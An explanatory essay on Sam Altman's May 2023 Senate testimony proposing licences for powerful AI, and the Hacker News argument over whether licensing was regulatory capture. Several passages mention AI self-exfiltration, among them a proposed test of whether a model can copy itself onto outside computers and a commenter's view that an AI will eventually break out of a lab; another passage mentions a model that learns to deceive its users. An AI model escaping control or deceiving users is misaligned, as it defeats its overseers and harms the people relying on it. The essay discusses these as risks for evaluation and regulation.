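# Hacker News on Sam Altman's Senate testimony and AI licensing proposal, May 2023

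## The May 2023 hearing and the Hacker News discussion of it

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before the US Congress for the first time. He told a Senate subcommittee that companies should need a government licence to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT the previous November. His proposal started an argument on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers and startup founders. Some commenters saw it as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. They thought licences would protect OpenAI from open-source developers and smaller companies. Other commenters wanted AI regulated, or doubted that a licence would protect OpenAI from well-funded competitors.

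Hacker News is a site where users post links, vote on them, comment on them and reply to one another in threads. Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises young startups, runs the site. Altman was Y Combinator's president from 2014 to 2019, so users were arguing about his motives on his former employer's website.

### The hearing

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law held the hearing under the title "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". The text comes from Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), which Tech Policy Press rushed out the same day. A few answers are blank and some are attributed to the wrong speaker, but the meaning is usually clear. The chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The three witnesses were Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief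 privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, who had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of the field's methods.

The mood was friendly. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the night before and that several of them came away impressed. Senators from both parties said that Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Marcus told the senators that OpenAI had drifted from its mission and was now largely beholden to Microsoft, but he also said that Altman's sincerity about the dangers was obvious to someone sitting next to him. When John Kennedy of Louisiana asked Altman whether he made a lot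 of money, Altman replied that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid only enough for health insurance, though the rules he wanted might still have helped the company.

### What Altman proposed

Altman's proposal was tentative at first. Bartz and Dastin of Reuters, who saw his written testimony in advance, described it in *OpenAI chief goes before US Congress to propose licenses for building AI* as advocating "licensing or registration requirements" for AI with certain capabilities. Companies would also test their systems before release and publish the results. Licensing is much stricter than registration, because the developer needs permission that the government can later withdraw, rather than just having to tell the government that a model exists. In his spoken opening, Altman was also tentative, saying the United States "might consider" licensing and testing for models above some threshold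 of capability.

The senators pushed Altman towards a stricter version of licensing. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power. He said nobody can just decide to build a reactor, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission governs how you build it and issues the licence. He asked whether Altman agreed that his tools should need a licence too. "We've been calling for this," Altman answered. Graham then described an agency, nimbler and smarter than Congress, that could revoke a licence and put a company out of business. Altman said he would be enthusiastic about such an agency, and that it should clearly have that power. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, returned to the nuclear comparison later in the hearing, Altman called it a great analogy.

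His most complete statement came when Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules in plain English. Hendrix has Altman answering with a short programme:

- A new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", can revoke the licence, and enforces safety standards.
- Safety standards built around dangerous capabilities, with specific tests that a model must pass before release. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
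- Audits by independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, who would check the model against the stated thresholds.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman replied, "I love my current job." At the hearing, Altman was asking for something very close to mandatory government approval before release. By 2025 he was calling such approval "disastrous", according to a summary in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.

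Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any licensing law would have to define which models it covered. Altman told him the easiest line to draw was a compute threshold, set by the amount of computation used to train a model. It would have to change over time, because more efficient algorithms produce more capable models from the same computation. He preferred a capability threshold, set by what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. He wanted to send examples later, but when Ossoff pressed him to "opine", he offered a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and a model that could help create new biological agents.

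Altman gave Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, a different answer about the scope of licensing. She said she could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast, and that a rule on labelling generated images hardly required one. Altman agreed about the labels and said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He meant it for AI approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and he was not sure how long that would take.

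These answers are hard to reconcile. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had told Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, that current models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. If persuasion triggers the licence, a regulator could argue that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, already needed one. Bartz and Dastin, working from the written testimony, had likewise described licences for AI "like the kind underpinning its chatbot". The proposal would have bound nobody in 2023 under Altman's answer to Hirono, but it might have bound OpenAI and a few rivals straight away under his answer to Ossoff.

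Altman was more consistent about who should be exempt. He told Ossoff that a new law must not stop the work of smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale, though "there still may need to be some rules there". When Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said he feared that it might slow American industry until China or somebody else moved ahead, and that it might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. But he also said of startups and open-source projects, "We still need them to comply with things", since a smaller model can also do great harm, without specifying what they should comply with.

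Altman described the exemption more clearly in a separate statement about superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability, which the blog Jabberwocking quotes. He wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. The blogger complained that this left almost nothing to regulate, because systems above the threshold were nearly twenty years away. This is nearly the opposite of the Hacker News complaint, and the threshold is vague enough to allow for both.

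Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that a handful of companies would end up controlling the technology. Hendrix records that Altman largely agreed, saying that only a small number of firms would have the resources to train the true frontier models. Altman saw danger in that but also an advantage, since the government would have fewer developers to watch closely. He said small businesses would mostly build on models like OpenAI's, though some startups were creating their own.

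Altman also wanted the United States to act first and then set international standards that other countries would join, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He argued that American influence over the supply of advanced chips made this more practical than it sounded. Marcus had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but Altman did not want a halt. He said that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but that audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause of fixed length.

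Altman made these proposals because of how much harm AI could do. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he told Blumenthal. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, a commentary on the hearing, found the answer vague and compared it with an interview from earlier that year, in which he had described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us".

### Marcus's safety review and Montgomery's precision regulation

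Marcus also wanted an agency, but on a larger scale, with a cabinet-level organisation in Washington and eventually an international body. His model was the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before they go on sale. A developer would make a safety case explaining why the benefits of its system outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would examine it before the system was released to about a hundred million people. The agency would keep monitoring products after release and could order them off the market.

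That figure gives Marcus's scheme a different trigger from Altman's. Marcus cared about the size of the audience, and he was willing to let developers release systems to a million or even ten million people first, so that problems came out early. But one of his own examples doesn't fit that trigger well. He told Hirono that he was frightened by AutoGPT, open-source software from outside OpenAI that gave a language model access to the internet and to source code. He said an external agency ought to want reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such a thing. On this point, Marcus's rules might have applied to a small open-source project sooner than Altman's would have.

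Montgomery proposed what IBM calls precision regulation, which means regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. The strictest rules would apply to the uses with the greatest risk to people, and the law would define those uses clearly. Companies would have to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, companies would also have to assess the system's effects, including bias, and show the results. She told Chris Coons of Delaware that the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, took much the same approach.

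Christina Montgomery of IBM resisted a new agency, and Graham pressed her on it. She said she would "have some nuances" and that the country should build on the regulators it already had. When he asked whether there should be an agency for the technology, she answered "I don't think so", though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. She later told Coons that a new agency would mean delay, while existing regulators could deal with present harms now. Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. When Booker later asked whether she could imagine a specialised agency, she said "Oh, absolutely". Hirono raised the best objection to regulating AI by its use. The same model that writes a joke can write material for an election fraud, so regulators would have to work out what a general-purpose tool is for.

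Concerns about regulatory capture came up at the hearing as well as on Hacker News. Right after Altman answered Welch about the perils of an agency, Marcus fully agreed with his list and added regulatory capture to it. He said the government might appear to act while nothing really changed, and the burden of the rules would "keep out the little players". Hawley said more bluntly that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that he would rather give people a clear right to sue AI companies. Marcus thought that lawsuits would be too slow and that the law had too many gaps. Blumenthal, who favoured regulation, warned in Hendrix's transcript that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger", and that companies would outmanoeuvre any agency without its own scientific experts.

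### The discussion as a source

The main Hacker News thread, item 35960125, was titled "Sam Altman goes before US Congress to propose licenses for building AI" and linked to the Reuters story. It is listed first in HN AI Newsletter's digest *Last Week's AI Highlights from HN #5*, which gives no vote or comment totals. In a version of the story published before Altman testified, Bartz and Dastin described what he "plans to tell Congress on Tuesday" and reported a warning from technology experts that licences might crowd out smaller players. The digest's summary of the linked page covers Altman's remarks on election integrity as well as his licensing idea, so Reuters probably updated the article after the hearing under the same headline.

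Hacker News numbers its posts in sequence, and this one has a lower number than the digest's other posts about the hearing, which include links to the Wall Street Journal's report and a Bloomberg story about Blumenthal's ChatGPT speech. The discussion therefore probably began with the preview. If so, the earliest commenters would have read about licences for AI like ChatGPT's, but not about the exemption for startups and open source, which the preview doesn't mention and Altman explained only when senators questioned him.

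Hacker News users were already interested in open-source AI, and those who had got models working at home may have seen a proposal to license AI differently from people who hadn't. In the same week, according to HN AI Newsletter, users shared a guide to running Llama 13B, a language model from Meta, on a graphics card with six gigabytes of memory. They also shared an Economist article about a leaked Google memo on the boom in open-source AI, and a letter to the Senate in which Stability AI defended open models. "Open source" in these discussions usually meant what people now call an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

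Much of the argument is in two sub-threads, each made up of one comment and all the replies under it. The longer one begins with a form letter for people to send to their senators. Its writer, an engineer whose employer makes AI-enabled products, objects to the message that Altman "is sharing with the Judiciary committee today", which dates the letter to 16 May. Another commenter asks whether someone is "just arguing against what you imagine Altman will say", which seems to have been written before the testimony. Few of the other comments show what time they were written. The shorter sub-thread begins with a question about which proposed regulation would seriously stop anyone from starting an AI company, and it mentions neither the hearing nor a date.

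Both sub-threads exist as plain-text copies without usernames, votes or indentation. Neighbouring comments that look like an exchange may be unrelated, and five attacks on Altman could come from five people or from one. The copies also lack a thread number, so either sub-thread might belong to one of the other posts about the hearing. A tally of comments for and against licensing would therefore be very weak evidence of opinion on Hacker News. A few commenters do declare an interest, including the engineer with the form letter and another person who works in AI and would welcome thoughtful regulation.

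## The case that licensing would protect OpenAI from competitors

The critics on Hacker News thought that OpenAI had a lead over its competitors but no moat, or lasting advantage, to protect it from them, and that a licence could provide one. They made this case in scattered comments, and two of them put it in letters to the Senate.

### Two letters to senators

The engineer's form letter is the milder of the two. The engineer writes that Altman "wants to create regulatory roadblocks to developing AI", and that their company could not have invested in AI if those roadblocks had existed two years earlier. Instead, the engineer says, AI is about to bring well-paid jobs to the company's factories in the state. The engineer accepts that AI needs regulation, but wants it to cover products ready for widespread use and leave companies and individuals free to do research. The engineer mentions competition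 only once, in brackets, writing that aggressive regulation "will only serve to give them a monopoly over AI". Elsewhere, the engineer dismisses the fear of an AI hacking its way out of a laboratory and asks Congress to look at jobs, the electric grid and medical decisions.

The claim about the engineer's own company is doubtful, because a manufacturer that adds AI to its products would probably have fallen well below the threshold Altman described. Licensing might still have hurt the company by reducing the number of models it could build on or raising their price, but the engineer didn't argue that.

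Another commenter offered a blunter letter, telling the senator it was "painfully obvious" that Altman was trying to "set up rent-seeking conditions for OpenAI" and to crush its open-source competitors. Rent-seeking means pursuing profit through favourable rules instead of a better or cheaper product. The commenter promised to watch the senator's campaign finances for bribery and signed off with hugs and a kiss. Someone else, who had written to members of Congress about ten times, said the only letter that went unanswered was one that mentioned a senator's donations from Monsanto.

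Neither letter explains how a licence would hold back open-source developers. Other commenters supplied the missing steps.

### Open models and the missing moat

In the shorter sub-thread, one commenter predicted that the open-source community "will catch up in at most a year or two". The commenter expected OpenAI's models to improve too, but never again by as big a jump as the first ChatGPT, and concluded that the company was scared and wanted regulation to strangle its competitors. Another said the open model Stable Diffusion had "pretty much killed DALL-E", OpenAI's image generator. This commenter claimed, without giving a source, that Stable Diffusion had cost only $600,000 to train, and added that it could run on an iPhone.

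A third commenter argued that OpenAI was asking for "explicit whitelisting" to protect itself from bigger competitors. In this commenter's view, Facebook, Amazon and Google had the money and the computers, and Microsoft and OpenAI had now shown them how to use both. The argument works only if the regulator can reject applicants, because companies of that size could easily pay for compliance.

The leaked Google memo that users were discussing that week gave the critics much more evidence than one image generator did. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published it on 4 May, twelve days before the hearing, after an anonymous person had shared it on a public chat server. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, identifies the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer.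 The investor Warren Buffett popularized the word "moat" in business. Daniel's examples of moats include patents, a well-known brand, and a size that keeps costs down.

Sernau's argument starts with Meta's LLaMA models, which came out in February 2023. Their parameters leaked within about a week, giving people outside the big companies a capable model to experiment with. They adapted it with a technique called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a correction to them. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, which makes it up to several thousand times smaller than a full update. One round of adaptation cost about $100 and usually took less than a day. The corrections can also be combined, so one person could add conversation and another could add reasoning without retraining the model from scratch.

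Hobbyists soon got LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, and then a MacBook. A group from several universities released Vicuna, which cost $300 to train, and reported that it was about as good as Google's chatbot Bard. When Berkeley researchers asked people to compare their $100 model, Koala, with ChatGPT, people preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He wrote that open models "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed its stance.

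Anyone who believed the memo in May 2023 saw OpenAI's chief executive ask Congress to require licences just as the company seemed about to lose its business. Gruber (2023), a technology blogger, wrote in June that ever since he read the memo, it had seemed clear to him that Altman believed it too and was therefore "devoted to creating a regulatory moat".

But the memo is evidence of what one Google engineer thought, and Altman may have thought otherwise. Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with it, as did the other researchers they had asked. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also rejected its conclusions. Sernau himself called Vicuna's evaluation method, which used GPT-4 as the judge, "suspect". He advised Google to work with open-source developers and publish some small models of its own, and did not suggest asking for regulation.

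The $100 and $300 paid only for adapting a model that Meta had already trained at its own expense, and Vicuna was trained partly on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Open-source developers were still relying on large companies, which weakens the claim that they were about to overtake OpenAI. But this reliance also gives the critics another argument, because even a licensing regime that exempted every hobbyist could cut them off from new models if it stopped companies like Meta from releasing any.

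There is more direct evidence that Altman thought about deterring competitors. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison (2026) quotes from the court case *Musk v. Altman*, he proposed releasing a small open model partly because doing so "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". However, giving a model away is very different from calling for licensing.

### Compliance as a fixed cost

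By this argument, a licence would hurt small developers more than OpenAI, because much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. Lawyers, tests and audits cost roughly the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) gives this as the reason large companies usually find regulation easier to bear. It also lists safety standards and limits on computing power among the rules that AI companies might lobby for to keep others out.

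Suppose that complying with a licence costs $10 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue, but twice the revenue of a company with $5 million. The large company would still come out ahead if the rule removed competitors that would have reduced its profit by more than $10 million a year.

Using the same invented figure, the first year's compliance would make entering the market almost eighteen times as expensive if a model costs $600,000 to train, as the commenter said of Stable Diffusion, but only a tenth more expensive if it costs $100 million. So the argument works best if good models really were becoming cheap to train. If they weren't, computing cost was already the main barrier, as some replies pointed out.

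Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog, summarises two precedents from other industries, both given by the economist Sam Peltzman. Established drug companies can afford the Food and Drug Administration's trials far better than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman allows that such rules may still do more good than harm. Marcus had offered the Food and Drug Administration to the senators as a model, so the first example is awkward for him as well as for Altman.

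One commenter in the longer sub-thread argued that Altman's exemption for smaller developers, under which a company with $5 million in revenue would pay nothing, does not rebut the charge of regulatory capture. The commenter wrote that exempting small companies is "in fact built into the model" and that they become "feeder systems" for large ones. Once they grow enough for the rules to apply, the commenter argued, they have to raise a great deal of money to comply or find a buyer, and "most will just sell".

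The commenter gave no examples, but the argument holds under some assumptions. In another made-up case, a startup would be worth $30 million if it needed no licence, but it is about to cross the threshold, where compliance will cost it $10 million in total. As an independent company, it is therefore worth $20 million. A large company that already has a licence, with its own lawyers and testers, might be able to absorb the startup's model at almost no extra cost. The startup is worth nearly $30 million to that buyer, so any price between the two values leaves both sides better off. The startup has this reason to sell only if the buyer avoids the compliance cost, which it would not if the agency charged $10 million to test each new model, whoever owned it.

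### Two meanings of regulatory capture

One line of the shorter sub-thread reads, "This is classic regulatory capture." People use the phrase in two ways. Sometimes they mean that an agency set up to protect the public has come to serve the industry it oversees, perhaps because its staff used to work there or depend on it for information. At other times they mean that an established company has asked for rules that will keep competitors out. The second kind doesn't require a corrupt or timid agency, since honest and strict officials would enforce such rules best.

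Scholars were already writing in the 1950s about agencies that serve the industries they regulate. In an influential 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He expected any industry with enough political power to try to control who could enter it. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now closely associate the phrase with it. Later definitions can be very broad. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes one from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that covers special interests affecting state intervention "in any of its forms", which would include asking Congress for a favourable licensing law.

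Commenters in May 2023 mostly used "regulatory capture" to mean a barrier to entry. The United States had no AI agency to capture, and they were complaining about what a new one would do to open source and startups. The "classic regulatory capture" line directly follows a remark that, without "sufficient barriers to entry", investors' money starts a race to the bottom. In a later Hacker News thread, about OpenAI's request for relief from state AI laws, users argued over the definition. One thought it simply meant regulators working for industry instead of the people. Another replied that it took different forms, and that leading companies often want expensive rules to "pull up the drawbridge for new entrants". Someone else complained of "pulling up the ladder tactics" by the AI safety lobby.

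At the hearing, Hawley talked about agencies that go soft on the companies they regulate. Marcus warned about that and about requirements that small companies can't afford. The two problems need different remedies. Blumenthal wanted the agency to have its own independent scientists, which would make the agency harder to fool, but a startup that can't afford the tests would still need lower costs or an exemption.

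Capture theory explains little about Altman's motives. ProMarket (2021) notes that Stigler's theory has trouble explaining why new regulation is created, because industries often oppose it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, but says large technology companies have often exploited existing rules "rather than seeking to erect new regulatory moats". If that is right, a technology company that asks for a licensing agency is unusual, and the general pattern doesn't show why it asked.

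### Published criticism of licensing

Writers outside Hacker News soon made the same case. In the week of the hearing, Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* warned of significant compliance costs and of China catching up. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* followed a week later and cited the Google memo. Durbin had found it remarkable that companies would plead for regulation, but Techdirt noted that Mark Zuckerberg had told some of the same senators in 2018 that he was open to more government oversight of Facebook. It argued that big companies often welcome rules once they start to fear upstarts. It also quoted a magazine article which pointed out that anyone trying to catch up with OpenAI would need a licence, which OpenAI had not needed to build its models.

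Some critics had interests of their own. Techdirt quoted a tweet by Clem Delangue, chief executive of the AI startup Hugging Face, saying that licences would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few". The investor Marc Andreessen warned of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", and Fortune (2023) pointed out in September that investors like him might profit if startups could challenge the leaders.

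Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI reached a similar conclusion about the effects of licensing, though he thought Altman's proposal came from a real fear that AI could wipe out humanity. He warned that licensing could "cement the dominance" of Google and OpenAI by making it harder for startups to create their own models, and suggested that Congress might wait a year or two. Lee's argument is easier to defend than the joke letter's because it doesn't depend on what Altman wanted.

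In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard worried more about power than about market share. He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper that discussed licensing, and he noted that many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, just as nobody can make a computer that is impossible to misuse. A regulator that insisted on safe models would therefore have to deny the public direct access to them and allow only restricted services such as ChatGPT. Employees of the licensed companies would still have the full versions, which they could use to build better models faster than anyone outside. A newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the best existing model, and the board that gave permission could become "the most powerful group in the world".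 That power over entry would make the board well worth capturing. Howard wanted to regulate how people use AI and leave development alone, which is close to what the engineer had asked for in the form letter.

*Frontier AI Regulation* conceded that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, and that rules written with the industry's expertise might favour the industry. To counter this, it proposed also giving governments powers to act against abuses of market dominance.

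*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, another essay from 2023, estimated that it cost less than $1 million to train Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, on 384 graphics processors for 60 days. The hourly rates it quotes give a total of between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so the estimate depends on getting a low rate. It also leaves out salaries and failed attempts. Even so, a well-funded startup could afford this. The essay concluded that costs would keep falling until there were too many developers to police.

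This essay and Howard's both argue that no government can enforce a licence and that a licence would protect OpenAI. These claims seem to conflict, but they can both be true if the rule mainly binds companies that operate openly. A criminal group could train a model in secret, while a startup that wants investors and paying customers can't hide its product, so it would have to apply for the licence or stay out of the market.

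## Replies from commenters who wanted regulation or doubted the motive

The commenter who opened the shorter sub-thread didn't see how a licence would help OpenAI. If the company feared "another OpenAI eating its lunch", the commenter wrote, "raw compute" was already a barrier, and anyone who could pay for enough computers could also pay for compliance. Other commenters accepted that Altman might gain from his proposal but thought AI needed regulation anyway, and several suggested rules of their own.

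### Whether OpenAI needed a licence to keep competitors out

According to the computing argument, a company that can afford to train a model as good as GPT-4 will hardly notice the cost of compliance, and a company that can't afford the training is already unable to compete. If every company falls into one of these two groups, a licence requirement wouldn't shut out any more of them.

Several replies tried to find someone it didn't cover, and their best example was Stable Diffusion. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* attributes that figure to Emad Mostaque, whose company, Stability AI, backed the model. The article concludes that many companies could afford this, but adds that staff and data probably cost more. Another commenter expected language models to become ten times as efficient, and so affordable without a technology giant's backing.

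Efficiency has not made the best models cheap, however. Training costs have risen dramatically because developers have increased their use of computation faster than its price has fallen, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of the most advanced systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and count only five to ten American firms that make them. They also describe o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could beat many of the leading models at coding and mathematics. That supports the commenter who expected efficiency to improve, although this example came from an established developer.

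So the computing argument is strong for the most advanced models but weak for cheaper ones that are good enough for most customers. Whether licensing would hurt the makers of cheaper models depends on the threshold. A compute threshold would exempt a startup that trained its model with little compute, at least until the regulator lowered the threshold. Under a capability threshold, which Altman preferred, the same startup would need a licence once its model could do what the licensed models did.

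One reply answered the opening question by suggesting that requiring a licence to buy or lease enough powerful graphics processors "might just do the trick". That would be a serious barrier, but the programme Altman gave Kennedy included nothing like it.

Another commenter argued that a company's moat usually has little to do with how well its technology performs. Linux could in theory do everything Windows does, and the free database Postgres can match Oracle's, yet Microsoft is still one of the richest companies and Oracle's Larry Ellison "still owns a private island". OpenAI could build a moat by getting customers to write their software around its models, or by putting the models into Microsoft Office, and then it wouldn't matter how well open models scored. The commenter bet that no open-source product using a language model would appear within a year, although AutoGPT, which Marcus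 described to the senators, was arguably one already.

The claim that Stable Diffusion had killed DALL-E also partly answers this, but switching image generators is easier for someone who wants a picture than moving off OpenAI's models is for a business that has built its software on them. Another reply was that venture capitalists exist to put huge sums behind challengers, as they did with ride-sharing companies. If so, a product moat protects a company only while competing with it is expensive, and requiring a licence would add to that expense.

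Even if both objections are right, they show only that OpenAI had less to gain than the critics thought. Altman may not have agreed with them. Willison quotes an October 2022 email in which Altman wanted to release a small open model "before Stability or someone else does", so he evidently didn't think the cost of computing had already shut out small competitors.

### Whether the danger justified oversight

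In the form letter, the engineer complained that people who fear an AI hacking its way out of a laboratory can't explain how it would. One commenter, who was otherwise sympathetic, couldn't believe that the engineer had written this "with a straight face". The commenter had written fake login screens at college to collect other users' passwords, and later, as a system administrator, hacked into their own systems for fun. They had learned that security is "unbelievably hard", and they thought it almost certain that an AI would eventually break out.

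The commenter is right that not knowing how something could happen is a poor reason to ignore it. People who defend computer systems usually can't name the flaw the next intruder will use, because they would fix it if they could. But not knowing doesn't justify near-certainty either. The commenter's stories show that a determined intruder often gets in, but not that an AI would try. For that claim, the commenter relied on Rob Miles's videos about how hard it is to train an AI to have the goals its makers want.

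Testing would settle this better than arguing about who has to explain what. Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) says that the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, preliminarily evaluated whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own. OpenAI had arranged this voluntarily. The self-copying test Altman described to Kennedy would have made a similar evaluation compulsory for licensed models.

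Another commenter conceded that Altman might have an ulterior motive but thought people should still try to get "some sort of handle on AI safety". (The comment is missing a "not", but the sense is clear.) The commenter's reasoning is sound, because whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on who profits from saying so. Altman's motive would matter if his word were the only evidence, but the senators also heard from Marcus, who criticised OpenAI and wanted a stricter review than Altman did.

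This rebuts one bad argument against oversight, but it doesn't prove that AI is dangerous enough to need a licence, or that a licence would make it safer. Altman's interest becomes relevant again when Congress chooses between rules. If two rules would reduce the danger equally, someone who profits from a licence has a reason to recommend it, even if the other rule would harm competition less.

The same part of the discussion includes a stranger theory, that Altman knew how his testimony would look and expected the backlash to leave AI with no oversight. Nothing he said could count against this theory, because asking for regulation made him look self-interested and opposing it would have too.

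Other supporters of regulation worried about more ordinary harms. The commenter who works in AI and would welcome thoughtful regulation listed impersonation scams, misinformation, wrong answers with serious legal consequences, and severe economic displacement. Another was concerned about police officers using systems trained on biased data. A licence for the most powerful models would do little about most of these harms.

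### Rules from the first release

One commenter agreed with the engineer that research should be free and deployment regulated, but objected to delaying regulation until a product was ready for widespread use. In the commenter's example, a developer quietly gives a few testers a model that makes extremely realistic video, and one of them uses it to make fake pornography of a real person. The small release makes the harm worse, because hardly anyone knows that such a model exists and so most people don't believe the victim who says the video is fake.

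The commenter wanted rules to apply as soon as anyone outside the company could use a tool, and gave the examples of a restaurant, which has to meet health and safety rules on its first night however few customers it has, and a shop, which can't sell a raincoat made of gauze. The proposal is much stricter than Marcus's scheme, which would have let a developer release a system to a million people before the full review.

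One commenter argued that wide adoption is the best protection, because it teaches the public what AI can do, and that regulation would push development underground. Another compared this to a drug company's publicist making the same argument for untested medicines. People who take an unregulated drug can't tell what is in it or whether it works. The commenter doubted that the public would do better with AI, since teams of PhDs can spend weeks trying to explain one model's behaviour.

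Both analogies support rules from the first release, but they imply very different costs. A small restaurant can afford a kitchen inspection, but few small companies can afford a drug trial. Both analogies also assume that the product has a known purpose. A trial tests a drug against a particular condition, and gauze fails as a raincoat because a raincoat has to keep out rain. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test. Rules from the first release would also cover everyone, so they would raise costs for small developers more than Altman's proposal, which exempted some of them.

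### Existing law and the regulation of uses

Several commenters thought the law already dealt with most of this. One wrote that false advertising and misrepresentation are illegal whether or not AI is involved. Another compared AI with gasoline, which can burn down a neighbour's house but is too useful to ban. The most careful version of the argument was that serious harm from a language model almost always has a more direct cause, and the law should deal with that cause. On this view, if Congress wants to protect jobs or make the electric grid reliable, it should pass laws about jobs and the grid.

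This resembles the form letter's proposal and Montgomery's precision regulation, and it answers the main objection to licensing because nobody would need permission to train a model. But existing law may not be enough. One reader of Jabberwocking's *Should AI be regulated?*, discussing the same idea, pointed out that a federal law against unfair business practices isn't necessarily adequate for every new problem. On Hacker News, the best suggestion for dealing with fake pornography was that the law should grant people a right over their own likeness, similar to copyright.

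New rules about uses can also be more burdensome than rules about models. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could affect someone's access to a job, a loan or various services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed this paperwork to advertise a job on social media or to use a language model to draft the job description. A law like that could have hurt the engineer's employer more than Altman's licence would have.

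They also argue that rules about how AI is used come too late for some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users probably can't detect this and may be the ones it deceives. They propose regulating the largest developers as companies, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That threshold would spare startups and hobbyists, but it would also miss a dangerous model from a company that spent less.

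### A one-page register, and what counts as AI

The least demanding proposal on Hacker News was a public register. Each developer would file one page with a contact, a description of the model and its training data, and perhaps whether its intended use was civilian or "dual use" (both civilian and military). The commenter who proposed it thought the register would give the government a basis for later rules if it needed them.

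A register would cost a small developer almost nothing, and no official could use it to turn a competitor away. It also fits Altman's written testimony, which allowed for registration instead of a licence. But it wouldn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model, and the government might not learn much from it. For example, a regulator would learn very little if OpenAI registered its training data as Altman's testimony describes it, as including publicly available content, licensed content and content from human reviewers.

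Some commenters objected that "AI" is too broad a term to regulate. One compared the debate to asking whether the government should regulate software. Another asked whether scikit-learn, a free collection of tools for finding patterns in data, would count. This is a good objection to slogans about regulating AI, and it applies to the Texas bill, which covered simple systems as well as the most advanced ones. It is weaker against Altman's proposal, because scikit-learn would be far below any threshold he had in mind, though he still had to say where that threshold was.

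### OpenAI's post of 22 May

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described their proposal again in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wanted an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies deployed the results. It would cover only projects above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. Companies could follow such rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then adopt them. This was at least an attempt to answer the Hacker News commenter who had asked how American rules would apply to China or "a group in Russia".

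In this statement, Altman exempted models below the threshold, including open-source ones, from licences and audits. He and his co-founders also thought the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies. The exemption is the clearest answer to the charge that Altman wanted to license hobbyists. It also weakens the simplest version of the regulatory capture argument, because a licence that didn't cover models like GPT-4 couldn't protect GPT-4 from competitors.

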